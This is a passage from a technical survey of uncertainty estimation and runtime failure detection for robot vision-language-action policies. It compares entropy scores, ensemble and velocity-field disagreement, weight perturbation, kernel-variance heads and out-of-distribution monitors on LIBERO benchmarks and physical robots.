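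This explanation fits the other scores too. Among the nine scores that Keller and colleagues compared, the ones that tracked the demonstration count most closely also correlated most strongly with success. ACE therefore seems to have worked at first because the policy happened to scatter its actions on unseen tasks. An engineer can't rely on another policy to do the same, as the result for FastWAM illustrates.

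ACE was also a weak guide to which starting situations to hand over to a stronger policy. Keller and colleagues scored each measure on a scale where a random order gets 0 and the best order in hindsight gets 1. ACE averaged 0.29, falling from 0.43 before the new demonstrations to 0.15 after them. Token entropy (−0.06) and perplexity (−0.13) did slightly worse than a random order. Among different starting situations for the same task, none of the three predicted failure much better than chance.

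### Detecting failures during a run

Römer and colleagues tested whether uncertainty measures can predict, while a robot is moving, that its current attempt will fail. They scored each measure by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Random alarms would score 50%. Across two simulated tests and one with a physical robot, ACE averaged 61% and velocity-field disagreement averaged 72%. ACE scored 55% on one of the simulated tests, pushing a T-shaped block into place.

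On the physical robot, the researchers added unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan to the background. The robot still succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts, so a useful monitor had to tell harmless changes from harmful ones. The version of velocity-field disagreement that needed the least computation scored 68%. ACE and STAC scored 14 to 25 percentage points lower, one just above chance and the other below it.

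How an engineer combines readings over time also matters. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that averaging the token entropy of OpenVLA's actions over a whole run can hide the few seconds in which the robot makes its mistake.

Suppose a run lasts 500 timesteps, and the entropy is 5 bits during the 20 timesteps when the robot fumbles a grasp and 1 bit otherwise. The average is 1.16 bits, so a successful run with a steady 1.2 bits would look riskier. Taking the highest reading instead would catch the fumble, but it would also flag a successful run in which one harmless reading reached 8 bits.

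Tang and colleagues instead average the entropy over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of 70 timesteps, the fumbled run scores 2.14 bits. The steady run scores 1.2, or 1.3 if it contains the one harmless spike. The robot can update this score as it moves, with almost no extra computation.

They tested the method on four sets of ten LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts at each task. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A score that predicts failure no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

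| How the entropy is combined | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the run | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest window, reversals weighted | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All settings tuned on the same set | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| All settings tuned on Spatial | – | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.715 |

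Most of the improvement comes from the window. On LIBERO-10, which contains long tasks, it raises the result from slightly below chance to 0.699. Any window length between about 50 and 90 timesteps works similarly well there. Using the single highest reading did worse than using the plain average.

The maximum score over a run's windows tends to be higher in longer runs, even if nothing goes wrong, because they contain more windows. If successful runs stop when the task is finished and failed runs continue until time runs out, some of the gain could come from length alone. Comparing runs at the same elapsed time would show whether it does.

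The method in the third row gives more weight to entropy when a commanded movement reverses direction, because shaking may be a sign that the robot is failing. The evidence for this is mixed. When Tang and colleagues tuned the weights automatically, reversals got more weight than steady motion on Spatial and LIBERO-10, but only a nineteenth as much on Object and Goal. The settings tuned on Spatial also worked well on Object and Goal, so the weight given to reversals may not matter much there. The gripper command got the maximum weight on all four sets, which makes sense if many failures happen while the robot grasps or releases something.

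Tuning requires runs labelled as successes or failures, so the robot has to fail some runs before tuning can begin. The extra gain on LIBERO-10 also depended on labelled runs from those tasks. With settings tuned on Spatial, the result on LIBERO-10 was 0.715, below the 0.738 of the simpler method with weighted reversals.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee good alarms either. On Object, the fully tuned method predicted the outcome correctly in 69% of runs, but always predicting success would have been right in 68%, the policy's success rate. The method was more useful on LIBERO-10, where it predicted 74% of outcomes correctly and the policy succeeded 54% of the time.

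These results are the best evidence for single-policy entropy. It can predict failure and still be a weak measure of missing knowledge, because robots also fail at familiar tasks. For a monitor that only has to predict failure, it doesn't matter whether the entropy is aleatoric or epistemic. The engineer also doesn't have to train, store or run a second policy.

### Turning a score into a probability

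An engineer can convert any of these scores into a probability of success. Zollo and Zemel studied this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), using prompt ensembles, which average a policy's confidence over several wordings of the instruction, and Platt scaling. In its basic form, Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, to runs with known outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + exp(A·u + B)]

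Here u is the uncertainty score. If seven out of ten recorded runs with similar scores succeeded, a good fit gives a probability of about 0.7. The fit corrects a policy that is generally too confident, but as long as A is positive, it doesn't change the order of the runs, so it can't help a score that doesn't separate failures from successes. For the average entropy on LIBERO-10, the best fit would have A close to zero and give every run a success probability of about 54%, which would match the overall success rate but wouldn't help the robot decide when to ask.

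The fit also holds only while the relationship between score and outcome stays the same. In Römer and colleagues' simulations, SmolVLA's success rate on long tasks fell from 79% to 34% when the camera viewpoint changed. A probability fitted to the original runs would stay accurate only if the score rose enough to match that drop. If the score stays the same while the policy reaches for the wrong place, the estimated success rate will stay near 79%.

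## Can disagreement between a few policies replace the posterior?

Disagreement between two fine-tuned copies of a policy can partly replace the posterior. It is good enough to rank tasks by how much the policy has left to learn and to give useful warnings of failure. But it reveals missing knowledge only where training has left the copies different, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

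### Trained networks as posterior samples

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data, usually with different random starting weights or data order. Each network fits the demonstrations, so the networks should agree wherever the demonstrations determine the action. Elsewhere, each network's action depends on random differences in training. An engineer can therefore treat the networks as a few samples from the posterior over weights.

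The copies are only rough samples from the posterior, because ordinary training has no mechanism for reaching weights in proportion to their posterior probability. For example, the robot arm whose speed is (a + b)x + cz was trained without obstacles. Its demonstrations contain no information about c, so training on them never changes c. The copies' predictions for an obstacle depend on how the engineer sets up their training.

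| Training of the copies | Value of c afterwards | Disagreement about an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | Each copy keeps its own starting value | As large as under the posterior, if the starting values come from the prior |
| Different random starts, penalty on large weights | Close to zero in every copy | Almost none |
| Same pretrained start, data reshuffled | The same in every copy | None |

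The last row is too pessimistic for a large network, where reshuffling the data can change the way many layers respond to an unfamiliar image. But its setup is typical of large policies, because few teams can afford to pretrain one twice.

Copies can also make the same mistake, such as driving into the trolley parked on the left, and adding more copies won't help. In a small ensemble, the copies may agree by chance. If each copy picks left or right at random in an unfamiliar scene, two copies agree half the time and five agree one time in 16.

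### Early rules for handing over control

Robotics researchers first used this kind of disagreement to make training safer. In DAgger, a form of interactive imitation learning, the robot's own mistakes can lead it into dangerous situations during training. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, used dropout to estimate when the learner could safely act. A year later, they replaced dropout with an ensemble in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018). The learner acts only if

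‖ā − a_exp‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Here ā and σ² are the mean and variance of the networks' actions, and a_exp is the expert's action. If either condition fails, the robot carries out the expert's action.

With the first condition alone, any single τ is too strict in one place or too loose in another, because a deviation of five centimetres is harmless in open space and dangerous beside a wall. Menda and colleagues reasoned that experts keep away from danger, so a situation unlike the demonstrations is more likely to be near danger. The variance between the networks measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

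They tested this on a simulated pendulum with ten networks, setting the thresholds so that each condition on its own let the learner act in the same share of states. The variance condition let the learner act in states close to the training data. The other condition also let it act in states where it matched the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, they report safer training and a better final policy than with earlier versions of DAgger.

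*CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses the full rule as a baseline, notes that it needs an action from the expert at every timestep. A robot deciding whether to call someone can therefore check only the variance. Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly acts in one way. If demonstrators pass a post on both sides equally often, networks trained to minimise squared error all steer straight at it, so their variance is zero.

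Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, used dropout to decide when a simulated car should hand control to a person. They ran the driving network 20 times on each camera image, sorted the outputs into bins and calculated

U = (TD · H · VR + λ · SD)²

H is the entropy of the bins, VR is the share of outputs outside the most common bin, and SD is the average distance from the most common output. TD is the KL divergence between the current distribution of outputs and the one a timestep earlier, and λ balances the two terms. The person takes over when the sum of U over a short window exceeds a threshold.

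Cui and colleagues multiplied the first three measures because each was noisy on its own, so if the outputs are widely scattered but the scatter doesn't change, TD is zero and only SD raises the score. To collect training data, twelve people drove the simulated car for a total of two hours under each of three methods. Data from uncertainty-based handovers improved the network more than data from random handovers or from adding noise to the person's steering.

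### From mutual information to velocity fields

Comparing individual actions is a poor way to measure disagreement between flow-matching policies, because each policy gives a different action each time. If two identical policies steer past a post with an action of −1 or +1, equally often, their independently sampled actions differ by 1 on average. A policy that always chooses 0 disagrees with one that always chooses 0.5, but their actions differ by only 0.5.

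Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the method of Römer and colleagues, compares whole distributions of actions. It starts from the mutual information between action and weights. With M trained policies in place of posterior samples, this becomes

I ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_M)/M

Each pᵢ is one policy's distribution over actions for the current observation. This step is already approximate because the trained policies aren't true posterior samples and there are few of them. With two policies, the right side can't exceed one bit, however much the full posterior varies.

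None of the trained policies represents the average p̄, so the next step removes it. The KL divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that the divergence from pᵢ to an average is at most the average of the separate divergences:

(1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

This upper bound can be loose. If one policy goes left 90% of the time and the other goes right 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the bound is 1.27 bits. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the mutual information is one bit and the bound is infinite. VFD can therefore rank situations, but its value doesn't measure information in bits.

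The third step expresses each pairwise divergence through the policies' velocity fields, v₁ and v₂. Both policies start from the same random noise, so the divergence is zero at the start of the flow, s = 0. It then changes at the rate

d/ds KL = E[(v₁ − v₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂)]

The gradients of the log densities would normally be hard to obtain. But these policies learn to move along straight lines from noise to action, and for such paths the velocity determines the gradient:

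∇log p(x) = (s·v(x) − x)/(1 − s)

When we subtract one policy's gradient from the other's, x cancels and leaves (v₁ − v₂) multiplied by s/(1 − s). Integrating over the whole flow gives

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] E‖v₁(x_s) − v₂(x_s)‖² ds

where x_s is a partly formed action on its way through the first policy's flow. The formula needs no likelihoods, so it avoids the thousands of derivatives that an exact likelihood requires. It is exact for ideal velocity fields, but a trained network only approximates one.

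Finally, a sum over the N steps of the flow replaces the integral, and an average over a small batch of noise samples replaces the expectation:

VFD = 1/[M(M − 1)N] · Σ_{i≠j} Σ_s [s/(1 − s)] ‖vᵢ(x_s) − vⱼ(x_s)‖²

To compute VFD, the program follows one policy's flow and evaluates the other policy's velocity at the same points. If two policies have the same even split between left and right, they have the same velocity field, so the VFD between them is zero.

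The sum can be very accurate. For two one-dimensional Gaussian policies with variance 1 and means 2 apart, the true divergence is 2 nats, and the ten-step sum gives 1.99. The sum is less reliable when both policies are nearly certain of different actions. The true divergence is then very large, but the ten-step sum stops at s = 0.9, where the weight is 9, so the score depends on the number of steps.

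Römer and colleagues usually use two policies, made by fine-tuning one pretrained policy twice with the data in a different order. Larger ensembles hardly changed how well VFD tracked SmolVLA's success on the LIBERO tasks. Two copies therefore seem enough to rank those tasks, but every copy could still inherit the same gaps from pretraining.

They also checked VFD on a small problem with a known answer, where each input's output distribution had two peaks. Five models trained on inputs from a ring disagreed most on inputs far from the ring, and the pattern of disagreement closely resembled that of their actual error. Those models didn't start from the same pretrained model, so the test supports the formula more than the use of fine-tuned copies.

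### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

On the ten long LIBERO tasks, VFD was the score most strongly correlated with failure for all three large policies. The table gives the rank correlations, again with the sign reversed. "Generative uncertainty" starts every policy from the same noise, treats the resulting actions as Gaussian and computes their entropy.

| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
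|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Generative uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between sampled actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |

The lead is small for X-VLA, and FastWAM's figure varied considerably between the three training runs (standard deviation 0.17). Römer and colleagues also ran a separate test with SmolVLA in which they changed only the wording of the instructions, for example from "put both moka pots on the stove" to "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". VFD again had the most consistent relationship with success, so it also responds to unfamiliar language.

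A last-layer Laplace approximation was also compared with the second policy. The approximation took about five hours to fit per round of training, while fine-tuning the second policy took half an hour, and the approximation's scores tracked task success much less well.

SAVE, their method for choosing demonstrations, calculates each task's uncertainty, U, by averaging VFD over the task's possible starting scenes. It then picks a task at random, with a probability proportional to U^τ, and requests a demonstration from that task's most uncertain scene. If three tasks have uncertainties of 4, 2 and 1, τ = 2.5 gives the first an 83% chance, while τ = 0 gives all three the same chance. The random choice prevents a whole batch of demonstrations from going to one task that may need only a few. Both policies then train on a mixture of old and new demonstrations.

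The table gives the average success rate over the last three rounds of training. Push-T is the simulated block-pushing task. "Diversity" chooses scenes that look different from one another, and AMF estimates which demonstration would most reduce uncertainty across all tasks.

| Choice of demonstrations | Push-T (%) | SmolVLA (%) | X-VLA (%) | FastWAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.3 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 64.8 |
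| Diversity | 51.2 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 63.9 |
| AMF | – | 59.4 | 51.0 | 69.4 |
| SAVE with sampled-action distance | 45.0 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| SAVE with generative uncertainty | 54.3 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 70.6 |
| SAVE with VFD | 59.3 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 74.8 |

With SmolVLA, SAVE needed about half as many demonstrations as random selection to reach the same success rate. Most of the benefit came from choosing tasks (11.1 percentage points) rather than scenes within a task (3.4). The best statistical evidence comes from Push-T, where VFD beat generative uncertainty in nine of ten training runs.

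Römer and colleagues chose τ for each version of SAVE by final success on the benchmark itself. With VFD and SmolVLA, final success was 59% at τ = 1 and 67% at τ = 2.5, so an engineer who can't try several values of τ may gain less.

The three tasks on a physical robot were placing a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on others, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it. After 150 demonstrations, SAVE with VFD reached an average success of 47%, including partial credit for completed stages. Random selection came second with 39%, ahead of diversity and of SAVE with generative uncertainty. The weakest method reached 22%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts. If every attempt counted as either a success or a failure, the standard error would be about nine points, so the eight-point lead over random selection is at most weak evidence, and the simulations are better evidence that the method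 works.

### Warning of failures

VFD predicted failures with an average balanced accuracy of 72%, 8 percentage points above the best competitor, logpZO, which looks for unfamiliar observations. VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs (its true-negative rate), compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation, which also detects unfamiliar observations. Disagreement between policies is therefore better at ignoring changes that don't affect the task.

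The averages hide a trade-off, which is clearest in the physical robot's runs with unfamiliar background objects. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a fraction of the longest run's duration.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy (%) | Failures detected (%) | Successes without an alarm (%) | Time of alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 73 | 60 | 87 | 51 |
| logpZO | 70 | 90 | 49 | 14 |
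| Random network distillation | 69 | 98 | 40 | 16 |

The robot failed 67 times and succeeded 85 times. At these rates, VFD would catch about 40 of the failures with 11 false alarms, and logpZO would catch about 60 with 43 false alarms. If a missed failure could break something, an engineer might prefer logpZO, which also warns much earlier. VFD is the better choice if each alarm interrupts a busy person and a missed failure means only a dropped brick. On the drawer task, VFD caught 30% of failures.

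### The cost of a second policy

VFD requires fine-tuning and storing a second policy, and running part of it during use. On Römer and colleagues' graphics card, SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to produce an action chunk. The table gives the extra time and the balanced accuracy on the physical robot.

| Comparison | Extra time (ms) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three additional fine-tuned policies | 251 | 78 |
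| One additional policy, standard setting | 89 | 73 |
| One additional policy, one flow step and one noise sample | 32 | 70 |
| Copy with Gaussian weight noise, one flow step and one noise sample | 29 | 68 |

The robot carries out 15 actions per chunk at 15 actions a second, so it has one second between predictions. Even four policies can run in that time, and the five extra points of accuracy may justify using them. Fine-tuning and storing the additional policies is a greater burden than running them.

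The method in the last row avoids that burden. The engineer makes one copy of the policy and adds independent random noise to its weights, scaled to the spread of values in each weight matrix. Accuracy was similar over a range of noise levels, but too much noise in the vision-language part brought it below 46%, worse than raising alarms at random.

Adding noise to the weights works surprisingly well, given that the noise carries no information about which weights the demonstrations determined. Suppose we add noise of variance ν to a, b and c in the arm example. At x = 1, the variance of the predicted speed is 2ν in a clear scene and 3ν with an obstacle of height 1, an increase of half. Under the exact posterior, it rises about 50-fold, from 0.02 to 1.02. Weight noise measures how sensitive the policy's output is to small changes in its weights. This sensitivity is a good guide to missing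 knowledge only if training has made the policy less sensitive in familiar scenes.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, rely on the same assumption. They point out that dropout is hard to apply to a pretrained VLA that was trained without it. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), changes selected weight matrices by

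ΔW = (σ/√d) · A·Bᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, full noise needs about 4.2 million random numbers. With 64 columns each, A and B need only 262,000 between them.

The robot acts on the original policy and compares its action chunk with those of four altered copies, all started from the same noise. PFD's score is the variance among the five chunks, averaged over the last five predictions. Unlike VFD, PFD compares finished actions, so differences between safe actions can still raise its score. If the starting noise is near the boundary between passing a post on the left and passing it on the right, a tiny change in the weights can switch the action from one safe side to the other.

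Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 simulated runs in which they had moved objects or changed the objects' appearance or surroundings. PFD's average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.843 for ACE and 0.814 for the variance between samples from one policy. PFD beat this variance on all 12 sets of tasks, which is good evidence that changing the weights adds information that sampling actions doesn't. PFD did nearly as well with two versions of the policy, where its AUROC was 0.852, as with five. Lee and Har didn't compare PFD with VFD.

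Lee and Har tested whether PFD could detect failures when a physical robot trained to pick up a green cup was given a black one. PFD scored 0.862, but random network distillation scored 0.948. PFD needs no training, but σ has to suit the policy. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the physical robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40. Lee and Har found the best value using 30 labelled runs, including ten failures, so PFD still needs examples of failure before it can detect others.

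### When disagreement falls while the error grows

Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Researchers often use ensemble disagreement to tell when its predictions have become unreliable. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this can fail badly in Dreamer, a widely used method. Dreamer's world model compresses camera images into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change.

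They trained Dreamer five times on each of four simulated movement tasks, with five additional networks predicting the next internal description. They then used the world model to predict 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting points, and ran the same actions in the simulator to find where the body would have gone. The error in body position grew in both cases. Disagreement between the five networks stayed low from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar starts it was high at first but quickly fell to the familiar level.

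Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards situations that were common in training. Suppose a robot is 8 cm from its usual position and stays there, but the world model halves the imagined distance at every step. After five steps, the imagined robot is 0.25 cm from the usual position, so the error has grown from zero to 7.75 cm. If disagreement is proportional to the imagined distance, it has fallen to 1/32 of its initial value. The networks agree because each makes an easy prediction from the same wrong situation.

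Rewards were also higher in the imagined futures than in the real ones, probably because the robot was doing well in the common situations. A robot that learns from such predictions could become confident in behaviour that doesn't work.

The explanation is less well supported than the measurements of error and disagreement. It rests on two-dimensional plots of the internal descriptions, and Berger and colleagues call those plots observations rather than definitive findings. The problem doesn't affect every world model. In a comparison model that predicted body positions directly, an imagined run from an unfamiliar start became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

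It also doesn't carry over directly to VFD, which compares policies on the robot's current camera images. When Berger and colleagues gave Dreamer new observations at each step, its error from unfamiliar starts fell. But policies fine-tuned from one pretrained network could fail in a similar way if the layers they inherit turn an unfamiliar image into familiar features. The policies would then all respond to the same wrong scene and would probably agree.

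## Can one policy recognise an unfamiliar situation, and does unfamiliar mean it will fail?

One policy can recognise many unfamiliar situations by comparing its internal features with those from its training demonstrations, which takes a small fraction of the computation a second policy would need. But an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure, and policies also fail in familiar ones. A detector trained on failed runs predicts failure more directly, but someone has to collect those runs, and the detector is less accurate on new tasks.

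### A posterior that leaves the weights alone

Before a policy computes an action, its layers turn the camera images, the instruction and the robot's physical state into lists of numbers called embeddings. Keller and colleagues estimate how unfamiliar a scene is by comparing its embedding with those of the training demonstrations. Their "kernel-variance head" is a calculation that an engineer attaches to a finished policy without changing its weights or actions. It uses a Gaussian process, which needs a measure of how similar two embeddings z and z′ are:

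k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ controls how quickly it falls. For a new embedding z, the head reports the variance

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here k(z, Z) lists the similarities between z and the demonstration embeddings, K contains the similarity between every pair of demonstrations, and λ is a small noise constant.

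With one demonstration, the formula reduces to u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ). At the demonstration, k is 1, so the variance is λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.001 if λ = 0.001. The variance rises to 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ, and is almost exactly 1 far away.

This is the posterior variance of an unknown function at z, after noisy observations of it at the demonstrations. Keller and colleagues therefore keep a Bayesian posterior, but make it tractable by placing it over this function instead of the policy's weights. In their main experiments, K has about 1,500 rows, one for the first observation of each demonstration, and fitting the head takes well under a second on a graphics card. The computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, whatever the size of the policy. In a separate experiment, they included every tenth frame of the demonstrations so that they could score scenes in the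 middle of a task. K then had about 10,000 rows and needed roughly 300 times as much computation, which was still feasible.

The entropy of this Gaussian posterior rises with u, so entropy and u rank scenes in the same order. The information gain from one more observation is ½ ln(1 + u/λ), as it was for the robot arm. With λ = 0.001, the gain is 0.35 nats at an existing demonstration and 3.45 nats far from every demonstration.

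A Gaussian process's posterior variance depends on where the observations were made, but not on the values observed. The engineer can therefore fit the head without recorded actions or examples of failure. But two demonstrators who did opposite things in the same scene lower the variance as much as two who agreed. The variance will also be low at a demonstration that the policy never learned to imitate.

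### One policy against two

Keller and colleagues built two main versions of the head for SmolVLA. One takes features from the model's vision-language backbone, and the other takes them from its action expert, which generates action chunks. They compared both versions with scores that need a second policy, including velocity-field disagreement (VFD). For the test, they repeated SAVE, Römer and colleagues' method for choosing demonstrations, with 15 rounds of five requests and three training runs per method.

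| Score | Correlation with task success | Final success (%) | New demonstrations from 75 requests | Extra GPU-minutes per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 54.7 | 46 | – |
| VFD | 0.75 | 61.9 | 69 | 43.8 |
| Generative uncertainty | 0.66 | 64.4 | 63 | 44.6 |
| Kernel head, backbone | 0.77 | 65.7 | 75 | 1.0 |
| Kernel head, action expert | 0.75 | 61.8 | 75 | 12.0 |

A single policy did about as well as two on these measures, but the experiment doesn't establish that the backbone head is better than VFD, because the 95% interval for the difference in correlation includes zero (−0.02 to 0.09). In the original study, SAVE with VFD reached 67.1%, higher than any result in the repeat.

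Part of the head's lead may come from avoiding repeats. The pool included demonstrations that the policy already had, and about six of VFD's 75 requests were for those. Refitting the head with a new demonstration reduces the variance there to its minimum, so the head never selected the same one twice. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a better choice among new demonstrations.

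The saving in computation is much clearer. Over 15 rounds, the backbone head added about 15 GPU-minutes, while VFD added about 15 GPU-hours, including the initial training of the second policy. After training, the head scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes, while VFD took 38.8 minutes.

### Other ways to measure unfamiliarity

Earlier monitors also compare new observations with familiar ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework called FAIL-Detect and tested several of these monitors. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best was a learned density model of the observation embeddings. Römer and colleagues later compared this monitor, logpZO, and others with VFD.

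A normalising flow is a density model of this kind that learns to turn familiar embeddings into Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar embedding tends to land far from the centre of that noise. For example, suppose a feature follows a Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training data. The flow only has to subtract 5 and divide by 2, so a value of 11 lands three standard deviations from the centre. For features that don't follow a Gaussian, the flow has to learn a more complicated transformation.

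Random network distillation uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on familiar observations. The second network was not trained on unfamiliar observations, so its errors on them are usually larger. The size of the error is the unfamiliarity score. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines this score with action-chunk entropy. Neither FAIL-Detect nor FIPER needs failed runs for training.

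Seligmann and colleagues use a simpler distance. For each position in the action chunk, they compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the policy's last-layer features f over the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The distance scales each feature's deviation by that feature's usual variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to d² for the first and only 0.25 for the second. The features of a flow-matching policy also depend on its random starting noise, so Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise every time. They then take the largest distance over the positions in the chunk.

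The single mean can cause a problem when familiar situations form separate groups. For example, the earlier robot has practised grasping cups only at the two ends of a table. If one feature tracks the cup's position, a cup in the middle is exactly at that feature's mean, so it would seem more familiar than any cup in the demonstrations. The kernel head compares the scene with each demonstration separately, so its variance for a cup in the middle is more than 0.99 if both ends are three bandwidths away.

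VLA-FAIL adds a second signal, a consistency check like STAC that needs only one sampled chunk each time. It measures the mismatch between consecutive chunks relative to the range of the planned movement, so a difference of 1 cm matters more during a 2 cm insertion than during a 50 cm sweep. Each new reading contributes only a tenth of the running score, because a single change of plan can be reasonable. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold.

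The table gives results on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the LIBERO scenes and instructions to test whether policies generalise. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve. π0.5 is a VLA with 3.6 billion parameters.

| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Action consistency alone | 0.96 | 0.75 |
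| VLA-FAIL (both signals) | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The combination is slightly worse than action consistency alone on this measure. It raises correct alarms earlier with X-VLA, but not with π0.5. The physical tests give a better reason to combine the signals. Across six tasks with about 80 runs per policy, each signal did well on some tasks and poorly on others. Action consistency worked best when the robot's movements became jerky, and the distance often worked better when the robot kept repeating the same failed action.

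VLA-FAIL needs about an hour of preparation on the fine-tuning data, then adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction. Seligmann and colleagues also applied logpZO and random network distillation to the same features. Both need extra training, but neither did better on average than the Mahalanobis distance.

### Features that hide the difference

All these scores depend on the policy's features differing between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. They can fail under feature collapse, when a network gives different inputs nearly the same features. Imitation learning doesn't prevent this because it trains features only to predict the demonstrated actions, so the network can ignore anything that didn't help predict them during training.

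The arm was trained on 50 demonstrations at a distance of x = 1 from the cup, without obstacles. If the network's features are x and the obstacle's height z, and the bandwidth is 1, an obstacle of height 1 raises the kernel variance from almost 0 to 0.63. If the only feature is x, the variance stays near 0, and the arm would treat the obstacle scene as one it had practised 50 times. More demonstrations or a better distance formula wouldn't help, because the obstacle is missing from the features.

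One remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and can help the features preserve distances. Keller and colleagues decided against it because it would require changing and retraining the policy. They instead use the features that ordinary training produces, and acknowledge that these are not guaranteed to keep unfamiliar scenes apart from familiar ones.

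Their own tests include a change that the backbone head missed. They shifted the robot's reported gripper position by 3 cm, then measured how well each score separated altered starting scenes from unaltered ones. The backbone head had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and the action-expert head reached 0.62. A head that read only the robot's state scored 1.00. The backbone head's input also includes the state, but the head compresses that input from 2,888 numbers to 512, which may have discarded the information about the shift.

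A separate head for each input can also show which one is unfamiliar. When Keller and colleagues translated the instruction into German, the instruction head scored 1.00, while the heads for the cameras and the robot's state stayed at 0.50. A robot might use these scores to ask the person to reword the instruction or check a camera, although no one has tested whether such requests help.

But separate heads miss unfamiliar combinations. When the instruction came from another task and named objects that weren't in the scene, the words and the picture were each familiar, and all four separate heads scored 0.50. The action-expert head, which uses features that combine the inputs, scored 1.00, and VFD scored 0.97.

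### What the LIBERO tests reward

The correlations of 0.75 to 0.77 might suggest that these scores can predict failure. To find out what they reflect, Keller and colleagues tested a score that ignores the robot's observations and uses only the number of demonstrations n of each task:

u = 1/(1 + n)

A task with no demonstrations scores 1, and a task with 49 scores 0.02. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with task success, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. It was also at least as good as any of them at choosing which starting situations to hand to a stronger policy.

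The design of the test explains much of this. Before any new demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 70–88% of runs on the three tasks it had seen and almost always failed on the other seven. A score that only separated these two groups could therefore have a high correlation, and the count's correlation was 0.94 at that stage. Recognising which tasks the demonstrations cover is still useful, since no such count is available to a robot in a new kitchen. But it doesn't show that a score can distinguish easy starts from hard ones within the same task.

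Keller and colleagues tested that separately by running the policy three times from each of 50 starting situations per task. Before any new demonstrations, differences between tasks explained 71–76% of the variance in success, and repeatable differences between starts of the same task explained only 3–7%. After ten rounds of random new demonstrations, these figures were 27–37% and 20–25%. The remaining 44% was execution noise, where the policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed from the same start, so a score that depends only on the starting scene can't predict it.

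After those ten rounds, all the scores were close to chance at predicting failure within a task. The AUROC was 0.61 for the action-expert head, 0.57 for the backbone head and 0.55 for VFD. The kernel heads and VFD also differed in which starts they scored as uncertain. Within tasks, the rank correlation between the backbone head and VFD was only about 0.26.

These low figures are partly due to noisy outcomes. For reference, Keller and colleagues ranked each task's starts by how much better the stronger policy did in one run, then used that ranking to choose which starts to hand over in the other two. This ranking scored 0.27 on the handover scale, where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best, compared with 0.11 for the action-expert head and 0.07 for VFD. This test can't show which score is better, because LIBERO's standard starts differ too little and their outcomes vary too much.

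### Changes that matter and changes that don't

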